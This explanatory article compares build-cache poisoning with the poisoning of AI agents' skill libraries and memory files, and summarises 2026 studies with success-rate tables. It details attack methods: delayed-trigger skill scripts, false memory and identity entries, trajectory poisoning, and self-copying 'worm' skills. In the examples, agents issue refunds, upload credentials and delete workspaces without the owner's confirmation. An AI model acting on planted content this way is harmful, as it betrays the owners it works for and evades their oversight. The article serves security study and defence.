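Most cached files are code or data for a conventional program, while a skill can contain both scripts and instructions that a model has to interpret. A security scanner may recognise a script that copies passwords. It has much less evidence of an attack when it finds an instruction to send each finished report to a second address, because some companies want that. A model may refuse a suspicious instruction, but Wang and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's skill scripts run directly on the owner's computer without the model inspecting them.

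GitHub's cache normally serves one repository, with further limits between branches. Agents' stores vary much more in how widely they are shared. Claude Code's local notes belong to one repository on one machine, while a skill committed to that repository reaches everyone who copies the repository. A public skill can reach strangers who use different agents, because those agents share a format. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills from public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, or fewer than one in 600. The audit did not cover skills that agents write for themselves.

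### Why the same-output test doesn't work

TanStack deleted every cache entry in all its repositories on the evening of the attack and lost only some time. A build's correct output depends on its source code and dependencies, and the cache only makes the build faster. SLSA can therefore require the output to be identical with and without the cache. A difference may have an innocent cause, but it always needs an explanation.

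A skill library is meant to change what an agent does, so every useful library would fail SLSA's test, which requires the same result with and without the stored files. Voyager, for example, needed fewer rounds for all four tasks in the new world when it had its library. A poisoned library also changes what the agent does, so a defender who sees a difference between runs with and without the library cannot tell whether anyone has tampered with it.

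The distinction is less sharp for skills that only save time. Anthropic's script for listing form fields has one correct output for each document, and an agent could write the script again from scratch. A defender could run the original and the rewritten script on the same documents and compare the results, or delete the script regularly, as with a cache. The comparison could still miss a hidden step that ran only for certain documents.

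Many of the most valuable skills record a judgement, such as which supplier usually delivers on time or when to ask a manager for approval. The agent learned these judgements from experience, which may include the attacker's text, and there is no source code from which to rebuild a correct version. Rebuilding software from reviewed source removes the contents of a poisoned cache, but a fresh agent that relearned a skill from records of the same experience might draw the same false conclusion.

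Agents are also hard to compare because their behavior varies between runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues set their models to give the most repeatable answers for everything except choosing tasks, yet the number of rounds needed for the golden sword still varied by about plus or minus seven. A defender would need many runs to distinguish a small change from chance, and could easily miss an attack triggered only by an unusual request.

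Zep's service links a skill's claims to the recorded events that support them and keeps earlier versions, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious step back to its source and restore the version before it. The reviewer still has to decide whether the step is a good idea. SLSA's test avoids that decision because the build without a cache gives the correct output to compare against.

### The four conditions in agents

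An attack needs all four conditions from the shared folder example. Agents meet some of them by design, while others depend on the product and its settings:

| Condition | Skill library | Persistent workspace |
|---|---|---|
| A low-trust run can write to the store | Yes, if the agent saves its own skills while handling outsiders' text. If people write the skills, only when the agent can edit their files | Yes by default in OpenClaw and local Claude Code. Codex users have to turn memories on |
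| The entry outlives the run | Yes, because reuse is the purpose of the library | Yes on a user's own computer. Claude Code's cloud machines discard most changes |
| A trusted run reads the entry | Depends on what the agent is allowed to do in later tasks | Yes in OpenClaw if the owner has connected email or payments. Elsewhere it depends on the agent's permissions |
| The trusted run acts on the entry without an adequate check | Usually. Voyager tested only for success, and the SKILL.md standard requires no check | Usually. The model reads its notes as part of its context, and nothing independent confirms them |

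Voyager did not meet the write condition in its game, but a coding agent that reads public issues or websites can meet it, because the agent may save something influenced by a stranger's text.

Cloud products change persistence more than any other condition. Codex caches containers for hours, and Claude Code starts each cloud session on a new machine. A cloud session can still affect later ones by adding a skill to the repository. Anthropic limits this by letting Claude push only to the session's current working branch. If the team requires review before merging, a person must approve the skill before it reaches the default branch. A poisoned build cache bypasses that review, so a committed skill is safer in this respect, provided the reviewer reads the instructions as carefully as the code.

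Whether a trusted run reads the entry depends mainly on how people use the agent. A false note does little harm if every later task only formats text in an isolated container, but it is much more dangerous if the agent next uses the owner's email account. Many personal agents do both kinds of work with the same memory, because their owners want one assistant that knows them. This is like sharing one CI cache between pull requests and releases.

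The check is the weakest part of most current designs. Claude Code's users can open their notes and correct them, but few people are likely to do this before every session. Claude Code also asks for approval before a project's instruction files load text from outside the working directory, since someone else may have written those instruction files. In ordinary local sessions, it doesn't ask when the imports are in the user's personal instruction files, because it assumes the user wrote them, which is a safe assumption only if no agent has been able to edit them.

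## 2026: experiments with skills and workspace files altered between tasks

Khan left a program running on a reused build machine, where it waited for a later, legitimate job. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested similar attacks on AI agents. One group altered the skills that coding agents had installed, and the other altered the notes, settings and skills of OpenClaw, a personal agent that loads and updates its own files in every session. The attacks succeeded between 9% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of file.

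### A skill that turns harmful after its first use

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker publishes a useful-looking skill and has no further contact with the people who install it. The attacker knows what kind of work the skill is for but can't see users' files or requests.

The experiments covered two forms of the attack. In the immediate form, the skill is harmful from the start, and any task that reaches the harmful part can trigger it. In the delayed form, one of the skill's helper scripts rewrites another file in the skill's folder as the script finishes. The first task ends normally, and the harm comes only when a later task loads the rewritten file.

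The second task ran in a new container, with only the skill folder carried over from the first. The new container therefore gave no protection, just as GitHub's fresh runners gave none against a poisoned cache.

The researchers chose realistic targets from SkillsBench, an existing set of tasks that comes with skills and records of agents at work. For immediate attacks, they altered only files that agents had used in at least 30% of normal attempts at a task. For delayed attacks, they chose 12 pairs of tasks that share a skill.

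Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, then designed the attacks. It could check its drafts with a detector and revise any that looked suspicious. For each attack, it wrote a small program to check whether the intended harm had occurred. A separate reviewing agent discarded 30% of the candidate attacks, and a person who checked 40 of its decisions agreed with 87.5% of them.

The finished benchmark has 687 immediate and 192 delayed attacks, which cover 12 types of harm:

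| What the attack abuses | Types of harm |
|---|---|
| The data the agent handles | Sending private data out; making the user's results false or misleading; contaminating trusted data or settings |
| The computer | Weakening a file's access controls; changing, deleting or encrypting unrelated files; planting a backdoor; planting a lasting disruption; installing malware; corrupting system or tool settings |
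| The agent's authority to act | Diverting it to another goal; removing evidence of an attack; sending the attacker's message to someone else |

### Success rates and refusals

The researchers tested eight combinations of a model and an agent program. A refusal means the agent explicitly declined to follow the suspicious content.

| Agent and model | Immediate attacks: success | Delayed attacks: success | Immediate attacks: refusal | Delayed attacks: refusal |
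|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 37.8% | 14.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 51.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 42.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
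| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 32.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.7 did best, but its 9.4% attack success rate for delayed attacks is low partly because the agent never used the altered file in many runs. When it did use the file, the attack succeeded 41.5% of the time.

The attacks' success also depended on the program running the model. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the delayed attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time against Opus 4.7, about four times as often as in Claude Code. Against GPT-5.4, however, fewer attacks succeeded in OpenCode than in Codex.

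Ning and colleagues think agents refused delayed attacks less often because neither task looks harmful on its own. That is plausible, but the delay may not be the only cause, because the two sets of attacks differ in other ways. All the delayed attacks begin in a helper script, whereas most of the immediate ones are in documents, which agents are more likely to read. The delayed attacks also use only six skills.

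Across six of the combinations, the agent also completed the user's task correctly in 48% of successful immediate attacks and 38% of successful delayed ones, so the user often had no reason to suspect anything.

### False notes and contacts in OpenClaw

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues tested a live copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, a computer's files and a test account on Stripe, a payment service. They sorted OpenClaw's stored files into three groups: knowledge (learned facts and habits), identity (the agent's character, owner and working rules) and capability (skills).

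A false fact in an agent's notes can make an unusual action look routine. In one test, the agent recorded a false claim that its owner regularly issued refunds. When it later received a request for "the usual refund pass", it refunded a batch of payments without asking for confirmation. Without the false note, it asked first.

A false identity entry can make a dangerous destination look approved. The researchers had the agent save a web address as the owner's backup location, and in a later session it uploaded the owner's credentials there. Such an entry would be hard to check against other records, because only the owner knows which backup service they prefer. A poisoned skill can run the attacker's code directly.

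The researchers tested attacks aimed at 12 harmful outcomes. Half were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan, and half were actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling customers' subscriptions. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows averages over five runs, and the first row gives the results for the same kinds of request with nothing poisoned.

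| What the attacker poisoned | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Half of the knowledge tests planted the false fact earlier in the same conversation, so the knowledge row does not cover stored files alone. False facts in the memory file were usually more effective. With Opus 4.6, the attack succeeded 80% of the time once the false fact was in the memory file, compared with 40% when it was only in the conversation.

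Three of the models accepted at least 98% of the false memory entries, and Opus 4.6 accepted 75%. They accepted changes to their identity files somewhat less often.

However, the researchers sent their messages through Telegram, a chat app that owners can use to give OpenClaw instructions. A stranger who controls only a website would have to get the agent to treat the site's text as worth saving. The study is therefore better evidence of what a false entry can do than of how easily an outsider could plant one.

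### Scripts that run without the model reading them

The capability results combine two very different attacks. In some tests, the harmful part was text in the skill's instructions, and in others it was in a script:

| Model | Harmful text in the instructions | Harmful script |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100.0% |

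Harmful text works only if it changes what the model decides to do. After reading it, the model can refuse to follow it, and Opus 4.6 almost always did. A harmful script works if the model simply decides to run it. In one test, a skill looked up the computer's IP address as described but also deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background, and the model saw only the address.

A model can therefore be very good at recognising harmful instructions and still run harmful code every time. GPT-5.4 did better with scripts because it sometimes read them first and refused to run them.

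Ning and colleagues found a similar gap for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, where immediate attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time in scripts and 20.8% in documents. The pattern reversed for GPT-5.4 in Codex, where the script attacks succeeded 70.7% of the time and the document attacks 88.7%. GPT-5.4 had often resisted harmful text in OpenClaw, but these documents were written to fit the skill's normal work, so it may not have recognised them as harmful.

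### Scanners, warnings and protected files

Security scanners missed many of the altered skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 55.6% of the immediate attacks and 68.8% of the delayed ones when it used Opus 4.7, but only 21.5% and 5.2% with GPT-5.5. Snyk's Agent Scan caught fewer than 10% of either kind. Some attacks would be hard for any scanner to recognise. One added a formatting step that tidied capital letters, as many legitimate programs do. It changed "IT" to "It" in one of two staff lists, so a comparison of the lists reported department changes that had never happened.

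Ning and colleagues also warned the agents that skills might contain harmful content. They tested the warning on the attacks that had worked best, and nearly all the agents still fell for more than 70% of them. The rate would presumably be lower for the full set of attacks, but the warning was not a reliable defence.

In the next experiment, a second model approved or blocked each action. GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 4% of successful immediate attacks and 12% of delayed ones, but it blocked at least 40% of the runs in which the attack had failed. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs but missed over a third of the successful attacks.

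For OpenClaw, the best defence was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to follow before any consequential action. With Sonnet 4.5, it cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for knowledge attacks and 9.2% for identity attacks. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a script's hidden actions never went through the checklist. The researchers had to load the skill at the start of each session, because when they only installed it, the agent didn't use it on its own and most attacks still worked.

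Wang and colleagues then told the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its knowledge or identity files and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to at most 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers call this a trade-off between safety and the agent's ability to learn. That may overstate the loss, since an owner could approve a good change with a short reply. The requests would still interrupt owners, who might stop reading them carefully if they got many.

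As a simpler measure, which the researchers did not test, the agent's software could load a fresh copy of each installed skill for every task. This should stop the delayed attacks in the skill benchmark, because a file rewritten during the first task would never reach the second task. It wouldn't protect against a skill that is harmful from the start, and it wouldn't suit OpenClaw's notes, which are supposed to change.

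### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Attackers have already published malicious skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 98,380 skills from two public registries that did not vet their listings, and found 157 malicious ones. They collected the skills in January 2026, and an initial scan flagged 4,287. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, then examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, had published 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills.

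The true number may be higher, because the researchers did not run the skills that passed the initial scan. They also stopped each run after 60 seconds and based their test inputs on each skill's description, so they could have missed skills that activate only during a different kind of task.

The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The removals may not last, because attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts, according to *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious cases on the ClawHub marketplace.

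Most of the known attacks are fairly crude. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. In 86.3% of cases, the skill included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite.

A few skills were designed to affect later sessions. One, presented as a project setup tool, changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never ran the skill again. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes other skills that plant hidden skills for the same purpose.

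### Malware in Claude Code's settings

The malware in the TanStack packages of May 2026 also changed the settings of coding agents. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), it copied itself into the project's Claude Code folder and added a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically in response to events such as file edits. It made a similar change for the code editor VS Code, so opening the project could restart the malware. Uninstalling the infected package did not remove these files.

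Wiz (2026) also found that the files remained after an uninstall. VentureBeat reports that another security company, Socket, found the hook set to run at the start of a Claude Code session, whereas Snyk says it runs whenever Claude uses a tool. Either way, the malware would run again in later sessions. Snyk first saw this method in an earlier wave of attacks on 29 April.

Claude Code's ordinary software, rather than Claude itself, runs the hook, so even a model that refused every harmful instruction would not stop it. The hook is very similar to an altered compiler on a reused build machine, which later jobs run without anyone deciding whether to trust it.

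On some developers' machines, the malware installed a separate program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub credential still worked. If the owner had cancelled the credential, the program tried to delete everything in the owner's home folder, so owners had to remove the program first. Wiz found, however, that the program stopped by itself after 24 hours. Wiz also found that a bug kept the malware from working in the infected npm packages of two other companies, UiPath and Mistral AI, so installing an infected package did not always lead to altered settings.

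### What single-session tests miss

A tester who stopped after the first task would count a delayed attack as a safe run, because the harm had not happened yet. Ning and colleagues reviewed seven earlier benchmarks of attacks through skills, and none continued testing a skill in a second session. A tester could also find the change without waiting for the harm by comparing the skill's folder before and after the first task.

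*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 496 tasks, of which 110 use real malicious skills and 104 start with a harmful rule already in the agent's memory. In the memory tasks, an ordinary-sounding phrase in the user's request activates the rule. These tasks test whether the agent relies too much on its own notes, but not whether an attacker could have put the rule there.

The benchmark gives separate scores for whether harm occurred, whether the agent noticed the attack and whether it completed the user's task. Li and colleagues found that agents often avoided harm without recognising the attack. Opus 4.7 similarly avoided many delayed attacks because it never used the altered file. With a single score, this would count as good security, even though the agent might use that file in its next task.

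None of these experiments included weeks of ordinary work between the planting of an attack and the harm. During that time, an agent might overwrite a false note, or copy it into other files and make it harder to remove. A delayed attack could therefore be weaker or more persistent in real use than in the tests.

### How far the laboratory rates apply to deployed agents

These success rates apply only after a user has installed a poisoned skill or an agent has received the attacker's message. They don't measure how often that happens. Neither does the registry audit, which counted malicious skills but not the people who installed them.

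The benchmark's attacks were also better made than most of those on ClawHub. The reviewing agent rejected designs most often for a weak cover story (47% of rejections), and this screening probably raised the success rates. But a commercially available coding agent designed the attacks largely on its own, so real attackers could improve theirs without much extra effort.

Repeated use increases the attacker's chance of success. At the 9.4% success rate for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten pairs of tasks if the pairs were independent. Real tasks are not independent, since a user who keeps doing the same work may never reach the altered file. But a low rate in a single test is still not very reassuring for an agent that uses the same skills every day.

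The results so far do not show steady improvement. GPT-5.5 was only slightly safer than GPT-5.4 against delayed attacks, and Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the harmful text in OpenClaw's skills but none of the harmful scripts. Models released since then may do better.

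## 2026: experiments in which agents write the poisoned skill themselves

In the SkillHarm and OpenClaw tests, the attacker wrote the harmful skill or dictated the false note. From August 2026, several research groups published attacks in which the attacker only supplies material for an agent to learn from, and the agent writes the harmful skill itself.

A self-evolving agent reads the tainted material, draws a lesson from it and saves it as a skill, in its own words and under a name it chooses. The owner's own agent has then written the skill, which may not share a sentence with anything the attacker wrote. An ordinary build cache has no close match for this, since it returns exactly what a job saved.

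*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes the usual design of these systems. A solver works through a batch of tasks with its current skills. An evolver then updates the skills using records of those tasks, called trajectories, which contain the steps the agent took and the outcome. The solver uses the updated skills in the next batch.

The evolver already has permission to write to the library, so the attacker only has to influence some of the records. A rule like GitHub's, which gives read-only cache credentials to jobs that outsiders can trigger, would therefore not stop this attack.

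### SkillJack

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on SkillX and Anything2Skill, two systems that turn past work into skills. They divide the process into four stages: the system loads a record, transforms it into a skill, stores the skill, and later routes it to a task by selecting it as relevant. Their attacker can add a record to the collection, for instance through a pool of past runs that several users share, but can't edit the library or the software.

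Of the 150 trajectories the researchers prepared, 65 contained a harmful action that looked like a normal part of the work, 65 described similar actions in openly malicious language, and 20 were clean. The harmful actions were sending private data out, gaining extra permissions, making unauthorised transfers and leaving a backdoor.

SkillX produced skills from nearly every record, including 264 from the disguised ones. In its main mode, Anything2Skill made skills from only 27 of the 65 disguised records and from none of the openly malicious ones, so crude attacks failed in that mode without any special defence.

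The skills were much harder to recognize as malicious than the records they were made from. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. For Anything2Skill, the figure fell from 100% to 44.4%. Part of this drop came from the tidy names and documentation that the systems gave the skills. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10% when it also saw the name and documentation.

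The drop for SkillX is probably less dramatic than it looks. SkillX made about four skills from each record, and some of them may contain only the harmless parts of the work, which the judge would have been right to pass.

### What the 56.2% and 89.2% measure

Ying and colleagues report success rates of 56.2% on SkillX (18 of 32 tasks) and 89.2% on Anything2Skill (58 of 65). They counted a task as a success when the system selected a skill for it and the judge or a search for risky patterns flagged that skill as a violation. No agent carried out the tasks. A comparable test of a build cache would confirm that a release job had requested a bad archive, without running the build.

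The libraries also made it easy for the attacks to succeed. Poisoned records produced 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library, whereas a real library would presumably contain mostly legitimate skills. Harmless tasks also led to risky skills, in 3 of 15 cases on SkillX and 19 of 20 on Anything2Skill, so the high rates partly reflect how few other skills there were to choose from.

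Another problem with the measure is that the judge and the pattern search supplied both the detection figures and the success figures. A skill counted as well hidden if they didn't flag it and as a successful attack if they did. The most dangerous kind of skill, which works and looks innocent, would therefore not count as a success.

In a small additional check, the researchers gave a model poisoned skills for four tasks and examined the code it wrote. The code contained a dangerous operation in three of those tasks and in neither of two clean tasks. This is some evidence that selecting a poisoned skill leads to harmful actions, but the sample is very small and nobody ran the code against a live service. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-flash.

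### Eight attacks out of ten after deletion

The researchers then tested what happens when someone deletes the poisoned records. They used the same 25 tasks three times:

| Condition | Tasks in which the attack triggered |
|---|---|
| The agent has the poisoned record in its context | 17 of 25 |
| The system selects from skills made from the records | 10 of 25 |
| The same, after deletion of the records | 8 of 25 |

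The reported 80% survival rate is the 8 in the last row divided by the 10 above it. Deleting the records didn't change the skill library, so in the two lost cases the model may just have chosen differently the second time. The exact percentage means little with numbers this small, but the basic finding doesn't depend on it, because a skill stored separately from the records remains until someone removes it.

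The skill triggered the attack less often than the original record, which did so in 17 tasks. An attacker would accept a lower success rate if the skill survives a clean-up.

Ying and colleagues also tested defences on SkillX. A monitor that blocked known risky actions stopped every attack in 15 tasks. When they added a review that removed suspicious skills from the library, two attacks got through. With those skills gone, the system selected others, whose actions the monitor didn't recognise. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it is a good reason to test two defences together before relying on both.

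### Three tainted records in a batch of thirty

SkillJack's libraries consisted mostly of poisoned skills, which leaves open how much tainted material an attacker needs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* using SkillClaw, a system that collects sessions from many users and turns recurring practices into skills for all of them. Any user can contribute sessions, so an attacker doesn't have to break in.

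Each trial used 30 records, three of them from the attacker. SkillClaw then made one update to a spreadsheet skill. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the new text told agents to do what the attacker wanted, such as sending out credentials, deleting source files, downloading packages from an attacker's registry or turning off security checks. The text referred to harmless stand-ins, and no agent executed any of it.

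The attacker's behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91.0%. The rate depended on which model served as the evolver. It was 70 of 100 trials with GPT-5.4 and 100% with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models.

Repetition mattered a great deal, as a smaller set of trials with one model showed:

| Attacker's records | Records in the batch | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
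|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

This happens because the evolver is meant to ignore accidents and keep whatever recurs, and two matching records already look like a pattern. Adding 70 more honest records hardly helped, because they didn't contradict the attacker's three records.

The evolver rejects some material. When the unwanted behaviour appeared at one point in a record and had no apparent bearing on the outcome, it entered the skill in only 8 of 25 trials. But the evolver is checking whether a practice seems useful, so a harmful practice that seems useful can still get through.

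Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Trace2Skill, which analyses successful and failed runs separately before combining the lessons. The attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Instructions to switch off security checks entered the skill in 28 of 150 trials, compared with 146 of 150 on SkillClaw. The researchers say this is because Trace2Skill searches for missing steps that might have caused a failure, and switching off a check rarely looks like such a step.

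SkillClaw has two optional quality checks, one for incoming sessions and one for finished skills, and the researchers left both off. The checks don't assess whether a source is trustworthy, but they might have caught some of the poisoned updates. The trials also ended after one update. In a deployed system, agents that followed the poisoned skill would produce new records of the same behaviour, which the evolver could wrongly count as independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues describe this loop but did not measure it.

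They also point out that "authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance". The poisoned skill does come from the authorised evolver, just as TanStack's malicious packages came from its release workflow. A useful record would also have to list the trajectories behind each instruction and the users who contributed them. In a pilot, the researchers required support from at least three separate users before a practice could enter a skill. This blocked all 25 single-source attacks, though an attacker with several convincing accounts might still get through.

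Two other papers published that month describe closely related attacks. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) reports that agents can generate, store and reuse malicious skills after tainted interactions. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), the attacker only sends requests, and the evolver learns a rule that applies when a trigger is present. A test of the finished skill could easily miss such a rule.

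### The same attacks on other systems

These success rates do not transfer well. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods of Ying's and Chen's groups on two systems, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, nine times per combination. Of the 36 attempts, the systems rejected 24 and kept only part of the intended behaviour in 9. Only 3 succeeded completely, all with Ying's method on Trace2Skill. Chen's method failed in all nine attempts on Trace2Skill, where Chen's group had reported 369 successes in 600 trials.

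Zhang and colleagues were presenting their own attack, so they had some incentive to show that earlier ones were unreliable. But their later tests, which used different tasks and 15 records at a time, are less one-sided. In those tests, Chen's method succeeded between 7.1% and 93.6% of the time, depending on the task and the system. An owner can therefore infer very little about a different agent from a single percentage in this research.

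Their own attack uses records of genuine successes, so someone who checked each one would find that the agent had done the task properly. The attacker selects cases in which a certain step was correct and adds notes explaining how it contributed to the result. The evolver then treats the step as always correct and applies it where it isn't. In one test of language understanding, the agent's accuracy fell from 92% to 13%. However, the attacker needs considerable control over what the agent learns from, and the only harm in these tests was wrong answers on benchmarks.

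### EVOMAL: a skill the agent copies but never runs

All these attacks begin with records of past work. In EVOMAL, Wu and colleagues began with malicious skills that an attacker had already placed in the library, perhaps through a public marketplace.

An agent can call a planted skill directly, much as a release job uses a poisoned library from a cache. It can also read the skill as an example and write a new one that carries over the harmful code, which it then names, runs and stores for later. Wu and colleagues call this second use self-poisoning.

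The copy keeps the harmful code, so it resembles its source more closely than a lesson drawn from a trajectory does, but its name and the code for the task are new. The agents wrote 275 such copies in the main experiment, and checking for the planted skills' names would have caught none of them.

The library contained 232 ordinary skills and 8 planted ones. For each task, the agent saw the five skills whose descriptions matched it most closely. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The researchers chose the 153 issues that mentioned programming tools and asked six models to write a reusable tool for each.

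The agents could read the retrieved skills but could not call them. This restriction isolated copying from the danger of an agent running a planted skill directly, which Wu and colleagues did not observe. It also means the agents wrote new skills more often than they might in normal use, where an agent can run a suitable tool it finds.

### The self-poisoning rate as a count of tasks

The agent self-poisoning rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent writes and stores a new skill that reproduces the planted pattern. The rate was 41.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (64 of 153 tasks) and 20.3% for both GPT-OSS and MiniMax (31 of 153 each).

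The rate depends on whether the search returns a planted skill and whether the agent then copies from it. The search doesn't involve the model, so it returned at least one planted skill in the same 120 tasks for every model. DeepSeek copied from a planted skill in 64 of those tasks (53.3%), and GPT-OSS did so in about a quarter.

For comparison, the researchers removed the harmful code from the eight skills, along with added text that encouraged copying. The control column shows how often the agents copied the harmless code that remained:

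| Model | Tasks with a new malicious skill | Self-poisoning rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 57 | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56 | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 | 20.3% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 31 | 20.3% | 2.0% |

For every model, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The copied code also ran in an isolated environment with fake credentials, where nearly every copy contacted the researchers' test server, including 62 of DeepSeek's 64. This is much stronger evidence of harm than the routing measure in SkillJack or the text comparison in Chen's trials.

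For DeepSeek, most of the effect came from the added inducement. When Wu and colleagues tested the model with the harmful code alone, the rate fell to 11.1%, or 17 tasks. They take this as proof that ordinary imitation is enough for an agent to poison itself. That is probably right, but the rate is no higher than the model's 13.7% control rate. DeepSeek may copy harmful and harmless code about equally often, or the measure may count some code that only happens to look similar. They reported this test only for DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how the other five models would behave.

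A single planted skill among the 232 ordinary ones was still enough for DeepSeek to poison itself in 30 tasks. How well the skill matched the task mattered more than the number of planted skills. DeepSeek's rate was 84% on tasks from the testing tool pytest, 16% on those from the web framework Django and zero on those from the mathematics library SymPy. On the 347 tasks left out of the main experiment, the rate was 18.7%.

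Rewriting the planted skills' descriptions to suit one type of task raised the rate to as much as 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks, for Qwen). The control count for the same 15 tasks was already 7, so the attack accounted for only about half of the 13.

### The claim of a worm

A malicious skill that the agent writes can serve as the example for the next one. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the attack as a worm that can continue after someone removes the planted skills. They tested this by removing all eight planted skills after the first round and running five more rounds on the same 153 tasks. Before each new round, they replaced half the library with skills the agent had just written.

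To explain the results, they borrowed a formula from the study of epidemics. The expected number of new copies from each existing copy is

ρ = c × q × φ

Here *c* is the chance that the agent copies a malicious skill it sees, *q* is the number of tasks in a round that bring up that skill, and φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the next library. An infection should grow if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For Qwen, ρ is 0.442 × 18.25 × 0.910, or about 7.3.

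| Model | Predicted ρ | Final self-poisoning rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.3 | 197% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.4 | 119% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.6 | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 50% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.8 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5 | 2% |

The infection clearly sustained itself in Qwen, which was writing malicious skills in 104 of 153 tasks (68%) by the last round, when none of the attacker's own skills were left in the library. Gemma's count rose by only about eight tasks, which could be chance, and Devstral's fell slightly. Wu and colleagues count all three models as still infected.

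The infection almost disappeared with MiniMax and DeepSeek. With GPT-OSS it had halved by the end of the test. The claim that the infection is a worm is therefore well supported for one of the six models and plausible for two more.

DeepSeek had copied most readily in the main experiment, but its infection collapsed in this one. Its skills were so specific to their tasks that the search never retrieved an infected one again in 765 opportunities. Qwen and Gemma wrote more general helpers, which matched many later tasks. This is a problem for designers, who want agents to write general skills. Voyager's prompt, for example, included an explicit request for reusable programs.

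The formula predicted that the infection would grow in all six models, but it grew in only two. Wu and colleagues had calculated *q* by adding each malicious skill to the original library on its own. In the later rounds, the copies competed with each other and with the agent's other new skills for the five places in each search. The formula helps explain why both copying and retrieval matter, but an owner can't yet use it to predict whether an infection would last.

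The test conditions also favoured the infection. The tasks repeated in every round, the agent had to write new skills, and half the library changed each time. In another test with DeepSeek, where the attacker's skills stayed in place, the infection did not grow when only a quarter of the library changed per round. An infection might also fail to persist in a library that grows slowly, or whose owner rarely lets the agent add to it.

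"Worm" also suggests movement from one victim to another, as with Shai-Hulud, which spread between npm accounts. The infected skills in this test stayed in a single library. They would reach other owners only if the agents shared that library or someone published the skills.

The closest parallel to EVOMAL in CI is Khan's Cacheract. Both can outlast the attacker's original entry, and both need later runs to keep loading the copies. But Cacheract saves itself again whenever a job runs it, whereas an EVOMAL infection continues only if a model reproduces the code each time. This makes the infection less dependable for the attacker, and an instruction warning agents against such copying nearly stopped it in later tests. When it does last, it is harder to remove than Cacheract, because each copy has a different name and surrounding code, and skill libraries have no fixed expiry like GitHub's seven-day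 limit.

### Finding the descendants

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses EVOMAL to argue that deleting a poisoned record or skill is not enough to show that an agent has recovered, because the owner also has to find anything the agent made from that record or skill and can still retrieve.

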